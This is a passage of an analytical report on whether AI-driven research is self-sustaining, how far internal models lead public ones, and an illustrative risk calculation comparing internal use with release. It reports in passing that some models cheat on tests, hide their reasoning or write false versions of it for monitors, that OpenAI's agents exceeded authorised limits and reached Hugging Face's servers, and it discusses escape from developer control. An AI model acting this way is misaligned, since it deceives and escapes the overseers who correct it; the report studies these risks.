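The argument so far is about a future in which AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback loop could already sustain itself while people are still involved. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

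Cunningham and colleagues' test uses points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Historically, one more point has required roughly 15% more effective computing power, which better algorithms can supply. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so 15% more efficiency takes 15% more research effort. A model that is one point better must therefore make its developer's research about 15% more productive, or the gain will not cover the extra research effort that the next point requires.

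The recent gain is about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still unclear. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% a point, but meeting the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so the true figure may be well below 9%.

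Some researchers conclude that the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had. Claude's research decisions have also improved. In Anthropic's comparison with human researchers, Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

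The conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, for which Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates. If everything else in their calculation stays the same, the threshold moves as follows:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What it covers | Research gain that each point must bring |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Main training run, small models | About 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Main training run, largest models | About 18% |
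| 3-fold | Main training run (their choice) | About 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | About 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages, a 2026 estimate | About 7% |

The last estimate puts the threshold below 9%, in which case the same staff poll would mean that the loop was already feeding itself. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort produces less progress than the calculation assumes, and the threshold should be higher. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

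Ramez Naam, the critic of the task-length forecasts, thinks the shortfall is much larger and argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the increase needed is less than a doubling, from 9% to 15%.

METR's November finding that Anthropic's pace had about doubled came after both arguments, but it changes them less than one might expect. Between spring and October, the productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in polls tripled to about twelvefold. At the recent pace of 29 points a year, Anthropic's models improved by 14 or 15 points over that half-year, so the reported gain grew by roughly 8% per point, compared with 9% before. This suggests that staff became more productive because the models improved quickly, with each point adding about as much as it had earlier. The polls are weak evidence, but the 9% came from the same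 kind of evidence.

METR's finding of a doubled pace does not necessarily mean that the feedback loop has doubled in strength. Even if it had, the loop would still be two and a half times too weak by Naam's lowest figure.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, describes a loop that amplifies itself when the feedback from each improvement outweighs the increasing difficulty of further progress. Such a loop can exist before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without one. Higher research productivity alone speeds up progress but doesn't change whether a company has a self-amplifying loop.

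People can accept every number in METR's assessment and still disagree about an intelligence explosion, because those who expect one see the early part of a rising curve and sceptics see a one-off gain that will level out. If the loop is self-sustaining, the pace of research in 2027 should keep rising even in periods when computing power grows slowly; otherwise it should settle at a new level or fall back. Figures for efficiency at a fixed amount of computing power would help settle the question sooner.

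### Abilities the loop may not reach

A feedback loop in AI research can sustain itself for a while and then stall. Training an AI model involves many algorithms, and AI agents are better at improving some of them than others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that can pick apples only up to a certain height. The robot quickly clears the low branches, and further progress then depends on people or a taller robot. If two necessary processes each use half of the computation and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient, total computation falls only by about half. Some processes also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, code that already uses chips at 50% of their capacity can improve only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think "growth spurts" are likely, even if the loop is too weak for a lasting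 explosion.

Another objection is that the loop would work for algorithms but would not produce general ability. A computer can quickly test and score a new algorithm. People learn whether an AI system manages a factory or advises patients well only after using it for some time, and extra researchers cannot shorten that time. If a new generation takes five months of lab work and one month of learning from real use, then even infinitely fast lab work would make progress only six times as fast. The data from real use may be what general ability needs most. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

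In their model, Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop runs only through the narrow ones. AI could therefore improve quickly at software, mathematics and games, where a computer can check the answer, but slowly at messier work. They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all areas.

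Their reply to the objection is that narrow progress could lead to broader progress. A system that only optimises algorithms might discover a way for models to learn much more from each example, or to keep learning while people use them. Models could then learn much more from a little real-world experience. AI could also help design the practice tasks on which developers train models, which would replace some real experience with simulation. Neither possibility has strong evidence behind it, but both deserve some weight because people learn new jobs from far less data than today's models use, so much more efficient learning must be possible.

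The objection weakens only some parts of the risk case. Stix and colleagues' scenario, in which one company outcompetes human firms in almost any industry, requires broad ability and would have to wait for it. But breaking into computer systems is a narrow skill, since a computer can check whether an attack worked. Writing code that hides a flaw from a weaker reviewer is also a narrow skill. A narrow explosion would make internal models much better at exactly the things that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did in the summer of 2026, and the public might see little change in the products it uses.

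## How far internal models could pull ahead of public ones

A developer's internal models can be ahead of public models, rival companies' models, or both. If OpenAI and Anthropic both doubled their pace and stopped releasing models, their internal models would pull ahead of public ones while the two companies stayed level with each other. If only one of them sped up, but it released every model as soon as it was ready, its internal models would be barely ahead of public ones but increasingly ahead of its rival's.

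The lead of internal models over public ones affects how well outsiders can defend themselves. Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents in July largely with AI of its own, and it would have struggled against agents two years ahead of anything it could buy or download. The lead also matters for misuse by insiders and for how well officials can prepare.

A company's lead over its rivals matters most for the risk of concentrated power. A rival's unreleased model protects the public less than a model anyone could buy, because the rival has to notice an abuse and be willing to act. How much a thief gains from stealing a model depends on both the lead over rivals and the lead over public models. A criminal gang gains whatever capabilities it couldn't already buy or download, while a government with strong AI companies at home gains only the capabilities those companies lack.

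### Putting a number on the lead

A developer's lead over the public is the progress it makes between having a model and letting the public use one as good. In months of progress at the earlier pace,

lead = delay × acceleration

If a company holds a model back for three months and keeps improving at the old pace, its internal models get three months ahead of its public ones. At 1.9 times the old pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, the same delay creates a lead equal to about six months of progress at the old pace. At ten times the old pace, the lead equals 30 months.

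If the pace rises during the delay, the lead is the sum of the pace over that time:

*L* = ∫ *a*(*t*) d*t*, over the last *D* months

Suppose a company holds back a model for three months while its research moves at twice the old pace in the first month, three times in the second and four times in the third. Its internal models would then be 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 months ahead of its public ones, measured at the old pace. If research had stayed at twice the old pace, the lead would have been six months.

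The table also converts the lead into a difference in ability. The conversion uses Anthropic's earlier progress of about 15 points a year on the capabilities index and the rule of thumb, cited by Naam, that the length of task a model completes 80% of the time doubles every five points.

| Pace compared with earlier | Lead after a three-month delay | Lead after a six-month delay | Task length, internal against public, after three months |
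|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 6 months | 1.7 times |
| 1.4 | 4 months | 8 months | 2.1 times |
| 1.9 | 6 months | 11 months | 2.7 times |
| 3 | 9 months | 18 months | 4.8 times |
| 10 | 30 months | 60 months | About 180 times |

At today's estimated pace, a three-month delay gives staff a noticeably better version of the model customers have. At ten times the old pace, the public might have a model that can do a morning's work while staff have one that can do a four-month project. The last row extrapolates the rule of thumb far beyond the models METR has tested, so 180 is only a rough estimate.

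A lead can be measured in months of progress at the old pace, but the time others need to close it depends on how fast they are moving. A rival moving ten times as fast as before could close a 30-month lead in three months, while someone still moving at the old pace would need 30 months.

The formula gives an average, but real leads change in jumps because companies finish models one at a time. Forecasting AI Futures estimates that Anthropic made more than eight months of progress in the two months between releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and announcing Mythos Preview. At 1.9 times the old pace, it would have made less than four. Forecasting AI Futures also estimates that the length of task the company's best model could complete half the time rose from about 12 hours to 87. The 87-hour figure was converted from an index score, and nobody had tested the model on enough tasks of that length to confirm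 it. A company that kept such a model secret would have had a lead of eight months as soon as the model was finished.

Staff can also have an advantage when they use the same model as everyone else. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. The number is offhand, but more computing power does help, since a company can set thousands of agents to work on one problem or let a model try many solutions and keep the best. The formula leaves this out, so it understates a developer's advantage over an ordinary customer.

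### How long developers have held models back

The best recent evidence is METR's list of three Anthropic models that were still unreleased when it published its assessment on 5 November. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The table lists them with the two older cases that Stix and colleagues collected.

| Model | When the developer had it | Public release | Delay |
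|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early model | May 2022 | OpenAI released the comparable ChatGPT in November 2022 | About 6 months |
| GPT-4 | About six months before its release | March 2023 | About 6 months |
| Model 2 | Training ended in July 2026 | None by 5 November | At least 3 to 4 months |
| Model 3 | Training ended in August–September 2026 | None by 5 November | At least 1 to 3 months |
| Model 4 | Training ended in September–October 2026 | None by 5 November | Up to 2 months so far |

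The longest release delay on METR's list that put an internal model ahead of public ones was about six months, in 2022 and early 2023. The list also includes Unreleased 2022, a model Anthropic has held back for about four years, but the public has had better models for most of that time. The typical delay for a leading model seems to be three to six months, but that estimate rests on five cases from two companies, and outsiders tend to hear about the unusual ones.

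Measuring these delays from the end of a training run is also imperfect. Companies normally test a model for some weeks before any release, so part of each delay is routine. But Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview during its development, so their advantage began before any date in the table.

If no public model had matched Model 2 by 5 November, Anthropic's lead over public models was at least six to eight months of progress at the earlier pace. In that case, by the rule of thumb, its best models could handle tasks about three to four times as long as the best public models could. Staff reports also suggest a lead, as users of the strongest internal model reported twice the productivity gain that Mythos 5 users had reported a few months earlier. The lead may be smaller, because Anthropic kept releasing updated versions of its Mythos and Fable models in the autumn, according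 to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

OpenAI has published less about its timing. It said in July that it had never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in September because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. For models like these, the delay has no end date, and the lead over public models grows until the company releases something as good.

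*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. The sources are anonymous and did not quantify the gap, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist than satisfied ones. However, an Anthropic spokesperson quoted in the article did not dispute the gap. The spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had, for example, delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive,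 Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models.

Some of the gap is visible in mathematics. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with an unreleased version of Claude, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Mills also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. These results show that the companies have an advantage over the public, but they are weaker evidence of its size in other fields, because proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to check and the companies may have used far more computing power than a customer could afford.

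#### How a lead can hide an acceleration

Wildeford argues that people can see AI progress speeding up only if they count unreleased models. If every model is released three months after it is built, outsiders see a change of pace three months late.

Outsiders might not notice internal models pulling ahead if release delays also grow. Suppose a company speeds up its internal progress to 1.9 times the old pace and lets its release delay lengthen by 0.47 months every month. Each month the public then gets only 0.53 months' worth of the company's work, and 0.53 × 1.9 is about 1, so public models would keep improving at about the old pace. Over a year, the delay would grow from three months to nearly nine, and the lead would grow from about six months of progress at the old pace to more than 16.

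Epoch AI's index of the best public models has risen in a straight line since September 2024, which fits both this picture and the rival explanation that Anthropic was only catching up with other companies. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know when companies finished their models as well as when they released them. Companies could publish those dates without revealing how they built the models.

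### Leads over rival companies

Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These are one executive's estimates, and he has an interest in both. In the same essay he backed three bills to tighten export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and a short Chinese gap helps the case for them. He was also explaining why a six-week delay at his own company was a real sacrifice, which is more convincing if the race is close. He presumably judges other companies mostly by their released models, since he can't test their internal ones.

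At Anthropic's recent pace, a three-month gap between companies equals about six months of progress at the old pace, and a gap of six to 12 months equals 11 to 23 months. A gap that stays the same on the calendar therefore becomes a larger difference in ability as everyone speeds up. If all the companies moved at ten times the old pace, a Chinese developer six months behind would trail by five years of progress at the old pace.

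The calendar gap itself grows when one company speeds up before the others. Suppose two companies are three months apart and move at the same pace until the leader speeds up to 1.9 times that pace. Every month, the gap then grows by 0.9 months of progress at the old pace. If the follower matches the new pace after four months, the gap stops growing at about 6.6 months. If it takes a year, the gap reaches almost 14 months. The gap grows much faster at higher speeds. Every month that one company spent at ten times the old pace while its rival was still at 1.9 times would add more than eight months to the lead.

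The available evidence suggests that several companies are speeding up together. OpenAI's researchers now use agents heavily, and Mills's sources describe powerful unreleased models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. But METR has examined only Anthropic, and a company could be several months behind in automating its research without outsiders noticing. For now, there is much stronger evidence for a large lead over the public than for one over every rival.

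Open-weight models, which anyone can download, matter here because no company can withdraw them once people have copies. Chinese companies make many of the strongest ones, so Amodei's figure of six to 12 months is a rough guide to how far these models lag behind American models on sale. The delay before release adds to that lag, so if the best internal models are four months ahead of anything on sale, they are ten to 16 months ahead of the downloadable ones. At Anthropic's pace, even ten months equals about 19 months of progress at the old pace. This is the relevant gap for a criminal group, or for a small organisation that can't afford the best commercial models.

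### What pulls models out of the company

Money is the strongest reason to release a model. Todd observes that a developer needs revenue to buy computing power, which supports better models. Anthropic has also had to answer to shareholders since it listed on the stock market on 19 November. Amodei calls the company's recent postponements "costly delays", and some employees at frontier companies told Mills that they fear executives will put profit ahead of safety. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the pause, so investors did not obviously punish it, though the shares were also recovering from a slide the week before.

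The commercial pressure to release stronger models depends on what rivals do. A company can keep selling an older model profitably as long as nobody else offers a better one. Once a competitor does, customers start to leave and holding back becomes expensive. Companies that all hold back at once lose much less, so a shared pause in releases could keep public models far behind internal ones for longer than any single company could manage.

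Releasing a model also lets rivals train their own models on its outputs, or study what it does well and work out how to do the same, which they can't do while it stays inside the company. Zvi reports that Anthropic gave METR data attributing progress to specific members of staff, which suggests that a competitor could close part of a lead by hiring the right researchers. Such hiring would narrow the lead between companies, but not the gap between internal and public models.

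Scarce computing power slows internal research, which keeps the lead of internal models over public ones smaller. But it can also lengthen the lead, because a very large model is expensive to run for millions of customers. A company short of chips may prefer to run it only for a few thousand employees whose work improves the next model. That preference will grow as models become more useful for research.

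### What keeps them inside

Developers guard the methods behind their progress, as Anthropic did when it cut parts of METR's report. Mathur reports that Anthropic has also built highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and that it plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It is replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps write, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

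These security measures also preserve Anthropic's lead over its rivals, because leaked methods are one way rivals catch up. They have little effect on the lead of its internal models over public ones, which depends on releases.

Governments can also lengthen the lead of internal models over public ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns that it did not define. *AI 173 AI Pauses*, a post from that time, describes the Fable model as offline for a week, with the Trump administration insisting that Anthropic first fix a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The post argues that no such fix is possible, because a model that is good at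 writing secure code is also good at finding the flaws in insecure code. If a government sets a condition for release that a developer can't meet, the public goes without the model for as long as the condition stands, while the developer can keep improving it unless the order also covers its own research.

### When safety holds lengthen the lead

A company that withholds a model because it is dangerous often keeps using it internally. Public models stop improving during a release pause, so the company's lead grows at the full pace of its internal progress. At 1.9 times the old pace, each month of the pause adds to the lead what used to be 1.9 months of progress.

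Anthropic's own pause is an example. Model 2 finished training in July. If the company released nothing as good until the end of February 2027, and no other company did either, the delay would be seven to eight months and the lead about 13 to 15 months of old progress, roughly twice what it was in early November. That is an upper estimate, because Anthropic has slowed its own research as well. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model. It also moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. These measures affect the leads differently:

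| What the developer postpones | Effect on its lead over the public | Effect on its lead over rivals |
|---|---|---|
| General release | Grows, as long as staff keep using the model | Little at first; lost revenue may slow the company later |
| Full internal deployment | Grows more slowly, because fewer staff get help from the model | Shrinks if rivals use comparable models |
| Pretraining of the next model | Grows more slowly, because the next model arrives later | Shrinks by up to the length of the delay |

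If Anthropic goes six weeks without pretraining, then at its recent pace it loses the equivalent of at most about 2.6 months of progress at the old rate. The loss is probably smaller, because staff can prepare the next run and improve existing models in the meantime. Losing 2.6 months would use up much of a few months' lead over an American rival, but it is much less than a long pause on releases would add to the lead over public models. Making new models wait before they work on their successors also slows internal progress, though Anthropic's waiting period is only 14 days.

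The problems that delay these releases are mostly problems of control, and they exist inside the company too. Mills describes two. Reinforcement learning, which rewards models for passing tests, also teaches them to cheat on the tests. And some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people who monitor them. Withholding such a model from customers keeps them from misusing it, but doesn't remove the risk that it deceives its developer, whose staff give it the most access.

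Insiders disagree over what to do about this. Some want to reserve frontier models for internal use, which would widen the gap between the companies and everyone else for as long as research continued. Others want the companies to stop training new models. The gap would then not grow much further, and it would close as the companies released their existing models.

As a compromise, supporters of internal use have suggested that companies keep their strongest models to themselves and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. Customers could buy a new drug candidate or a proof without direct access to the model that produced it. Outsiders would gain many of the benefits of a stronger model, but a security team would still have weaker tools for defending against an escaped or stolen copy, unless the developers also sold defence as a service.

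## The case worked through under slow, middle and fast forecasts

The same calculation can compare internal use with public release under each of the three forecasts over the next three years. Let *E* be the expected harm from releasing models. The expected harm from internal use has two parts. The first is a floor, *F*, which covers harms that don't depend on the forecast, such as agents exceeding their permissions, theft and misuse by insiders. The second comes from the chain of events through which faster research could lead to a large and irreversible harm, *H*.

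Three things have to happen for the chain to reach *H*. AI has to take over most of a leading developer's research within the three years. The feedback loop then has to sustain itself. Finally, one developer has to gain a decisive lead, so that neither rivals nor governments could stop an abuse or an error in time. The probability of the whole chain is

*P* = P(automation) × P(loop, if automation happens) × P(lead, if both happen)

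and internal use is riskier than release when *F* + *P* × *H* is greater than *E*, which means

*P* > (*E* − *F*) / *H*

Suppose *E* is 10, *F* is 3 and *H* is 100, so that the harm at the end of the chain is ten times the expected harm from release, and today's internal harms are three tenths of the expected harm from release. The break-even probability is then 7 / 100, or 7%. All the numbers in the calculation are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them.

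| Forecast | Automation within three years | Self-sustaining loop, if automated | Decisive lead, if both | Whole chain | Internal risk, against 10 for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6% | 4.6 |
| Middle | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 6.3% | 9.3 |
| Fast | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 14% | 17 |

With these numbers, the highest-stakes claim fails clearly under the slow forecast, fails narrowly under the middle one and holds under the fast one. The floor accounts for about two thirds of the internal risk under the slow forecast and less than a fifth under the fast one. A reader who expects slow progress should therefore worry mainly about what internal agents and insiders can do now.

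The values for automation roughly span the disagreement over dates, although Lifland and colleagues, who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, would probably go above 0.7. The 0.5 for the loop is close to the share of Tadepalli's simulations in which an explosion occurred, though he warns that this share is not a probability. The 0.4 for a decisive lead has no published source. A lead matters most if an executive uses an obedient model to seize power. For the risk that a misaligned system escapes its developer's control, the last factor should instead be the chance that the system is misaligned and gets past the checks, which could happen at a company with no lead.

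### Which input moves the answer most

The next table starts from the middle forecast, where internal risk is 9.3, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Internal risk | Distance between the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation within three years | 0.2 to 0.7 | 5.8 to 12.8 | 7.0 |
| Self-sustaining loop | 0.2 to 0.5 | 6.6 to 12.0 | 5.4 |
| Decisive lead | 0.1 to 0.7 | 4.6 to 14.0 | 9.4 |
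| Floor, *F* | 1 to 6 | 7.3 to 12.3 | 5.0 |
| Harm at the end of the chain, *H* | 30 to 300 | 4.9 to 21.9 | 17.0 |

Each of these ranges crosses 10, so disagreement about any single input can change the verdict. Because the estimate is a product, doubling any one probability doubles the result, and the input with the widest range relative to its size has the largest effect. Timing matters more than the loop here only because forecasters disagree more about it.

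The lead has the widest range of the three forecasts because it has the weakest evidence. A value of 0.1 suits someone who thinks the leading companies will stay a few months apart, and 0.7 suits someone who expects a small head start to keep growing once AI research speeds itself up. Forecasters put far more effort into the date of automation than into the lead, even though the lead could matter more.

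The forecasts also differ in how likely automation within three years must be for internal use to become the riskier side. With the middle values for the loop and the lead, the threshold is a 50% chance. With the slow value for the loop, it is 87.5%. Someone who doubts the feedback loop can therefore accept most of the early dates for automation and still reject the highest-stakes claim.

No forecast of progress supplies *H*, which moves the answer more than anything else in the table.

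### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Some sceptics reject the highest-stakes claim without relying on late dates. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument of this kind in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a major technology, comparable to electricity, and expect it to change society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They also think people can stay in control of it throughout.

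Their reason is that new methods take a long time to spread from the laboratory to the rest of the world. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people begin to use the products, and organisations then rebuild their work around them. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric ones gained little at first, and the large gains came about 40 years later, once they had redesigned whole factories around production lines. Safety concerns slow some of these steps further. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have needed more than two decades of similar trial and error because developers could not let them learn from unlimited accidents.

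Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", so the speed of research has little direct effect on them. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they apply the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a model can't obtain a factory, a licence or a hospital's trust by rewriting its code.

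In the calculation, this means a smaller *H*. If a developer with far better AI could do only limited damage before the rest of the world responded, *H* might be 20 instead of 100. The break-even probability would then be 35%, and even the fast forecast would give an internal risk of only 5.8, compared with 10 for release. This makes the argument stronger than one based on a late forecast, which would fail if automation arrived early.

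In September 2026, after Anthropic published its chart of how much of its research Claude leads, Narayanan distinguished several things that readers of the chart tend to treat as one: delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code. These teams still need engineers, they ship software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear.

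He expects AI research to go the same way, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. He also suspects that researchers using similar models will converge on similar ideas, so that each produces more while the field advances no faster. METR later found that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, which is a bigger effect than this comparison suggests. The finding is still compatible with his main prediction that rising automation will not bring a sudden break.

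One weakness is that the original essay describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome and gives no probabilities. The chain fails in the median outcome of all three forecasts above, including the fast one, where it has an 86% chance of failing. Two people can therefore agree on the median outcome and still disagree about the highest-stakes claim, because that claim concerns expected harm, which depends heavily on unlikely outcomes.

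### Where slow adoption protects people and where it does not

AI companies adopt AI with little delay. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replies that these companies face little regulation, know how to use AI and start using their newest models at once. It adds that the most aggressive users set the pace, so the caution of hospitals and courts is a poor guide to how a company in a race will behave. It agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that automation will increase gradually, but a gradual increase can still be very fast.

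This reply is convincing about automation and the loop, since the developer is both the inventor and the first user. It is weaker on *H*. The AI Futures Project expects that a company with superintelligent AI could use it to overcome other obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. That assumes much of the power over outside institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt AI would easily gain.

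Some harms don't depend on outside institutions adopting AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They say misuse risk depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. The same reasoning covers an agent that leaves its test environment, which doesn't require anyone to reorganise a workplace first. Two months after the essay appeared, OpenAI's agents reached 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

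For these cases Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience, which means spreading defences across society instead of trying to keep dangerous capabilities in a few hands. Resilience works best if defenders have tools about as good as the attacker's, and a large internal lead would end that parity. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a lead would last, because rivals, especially states, can match the best models within months. If that lowers the chance of a decisive lead from 0.4 to 0.1, the probability of the whole chain in the middle forecast falls to 1.6%. But capabilities that spread within months also reach more people who would misuse them, so the same assumption raises the risk from release.

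Narayanan also thinks that the work left to people keeps them in control. He argues that they need not approve every task as long as they can check the process at enough points. But a developer in a close race has a reason to remove the steps where people slow the work down, and some of those steps are checks. His argument is therefore partly a recommendation about how companies should organise research, and it is less reassuring about what they will do without outside pressure.

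Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to the AI as Normal Technology guide that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break of that kind. In September he wrote that human control could fail in a closed loop without people, and that such a loop is a better target for regulation than computing power. The two sides still disagree about how likely the loop is and how far its effects would reach, but both see it as the danger.

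If *H* stays small only while people remain part of the research, it may be 20 in most futures but 100 or more in those where the loop closes. The calculation multiplies *H* by the probability that the loop closes, so it should use the higher value. The argument from slow adoption mostly lowers the risk estimate for futures that the chain already leaves out.

### Small probabilities of very large harms

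People usually respond to a slow forecast by arguing that a small chance of catastrophe can still outweigh everything else. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* based its argument on a roughly 10% chance that AI research becomes fully automated. At the time, OpenAI's best model could solve only 8% of the tasks in a test drawn from the company's own research problems.

A 10% chance of automation is far from negligible, but it is only the first factor. With the fast values for the loop and the lead, the chain has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2%. Internal use is then riskier than release only if *H* is more than 350, which is 35 times all the expected harm from release. The slow forecast needs an even larger *H*, while the middle and fast ones need a smaller one:

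| Forecast | Whole chain | *H* at which internal use becomes riskier than release |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of automation, fast values otherwise | 2% | 350 |
| Slow | 1.6% | About 440 |
| Middle | 6.3% | About 110 |
| Fast | 14% | 50 |

Someone who thinks the chain could end in the death of most people or a permanent dictatorship may well consider 440 too low. On that view, even the slow forecast supports the highest-stakes claim.

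But if *H* can be arbitrarily large, the argument works for any probability above zero. At an *H* of one million, a chance of seven in a million is enough. The same reasoning would let any far-fetched story decide the matter if its ending were terrible enough. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an unimaginable reward in return for your wallet and you can't be quite certain that he is lying.

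A probability of 1.6% is large enough to take seriously. Households insure against fires that are less likely, and the chain consists of events that serious forecasters dispute with data. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, makes one of the most detailed cases against an explosion but writes that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. A sceptic who accepted that would have trouble going below 0.1 for automation or the loop. However, the product is imprecise. If each of the three slow values could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the chain's probability could be anywhere from 0.2% to 12.8%, a range that includes the break-even point.

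A huge *H* also creates a problem for the comparison itself, because release could end in the same catastrophe. A public model might help a small group make a biological weapon, for example. Let *q* be the probability that release leads to a harm as large as *H*, beyond the ordinary harm already in *E*. Internal use is then riskier when

*P* − *q* > (*E* − *F*) / *H*

As *H* grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, and all that matters is whether *P* is larger than *q*. If the chain has a probability of 1.6% and release has a 2% chance of an equally large catastrophe, release is riskier however large *H* is. The argument from small probabilities can therefore show that internal use deserves attention, but showing that it deserves more than release requires comparing two small probabilities, and nobody has good estimates of either.

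### Later instead of never

A slow forecast usually delays the chain rather than ruling it out. If automation has a 20% chance in the next three years and the same chance in every three-year period after that, its chance within twelve years is 59%. With the slow values for the loop and the lead, the probability of the whole chain is about 4.7%, nearly three times what it is with a 20% chance of automation.

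That doesn't make internal use the riskier side over twelve years, because the other harms accumulate too. If release and the floor cause the same harm in each period, *E* grows to 40 and *F* to 12, and the break-even probability rises to 28%. Under a slow forecast, the danger is more likely to be concentrated in a later period. For someone who expects automation in 2033, the slow numbers apply for the next three years and the fast ones will apply in 2031.

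The economist Noah Smith questions the whole debate on similar grounds. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he calculates that halving the pace of progress would only delay an explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He also thinks AI may become dangerous without an explosion, since steady progress would make it superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

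If he is right about steady progress, *H* no longer depends on the loop. That makes AI more dangerous overall but adds little support to the highest-stakes claim. Without a loop, several companies would probably reach dangerous abilities around the same time, and the public would get them soon after. More of the harm would then come from rivals and users than from one developer's internal models.

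Smith gives little weight to a delay of two to five years, but such a delay matters a great deal if safeguards take that long to build. Fist and colleagues propose a way to slow down risky research if necessary, but argue that it will be impossible to carry out without preparation now. *Radical Optionality* argues more broadly for keeping policy options open, assuming that AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years and that nobody knows what form it would take.

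Suppose a safeguard takes two years to build and then halves the risk from the chain. Suppose also that under the fast forecast, the 0.7 probability of automation splits into 0.4 for the first two years and 0.3 for the third. The safeguard is then ready in time only for the third-year cases, which are three sevenths of the total, and prevents 14 × 3/7 × ½ = 3 units of harm. If the company starts a year later, the safeguard isn't ready until the three years are over and prevents no harm in that period.

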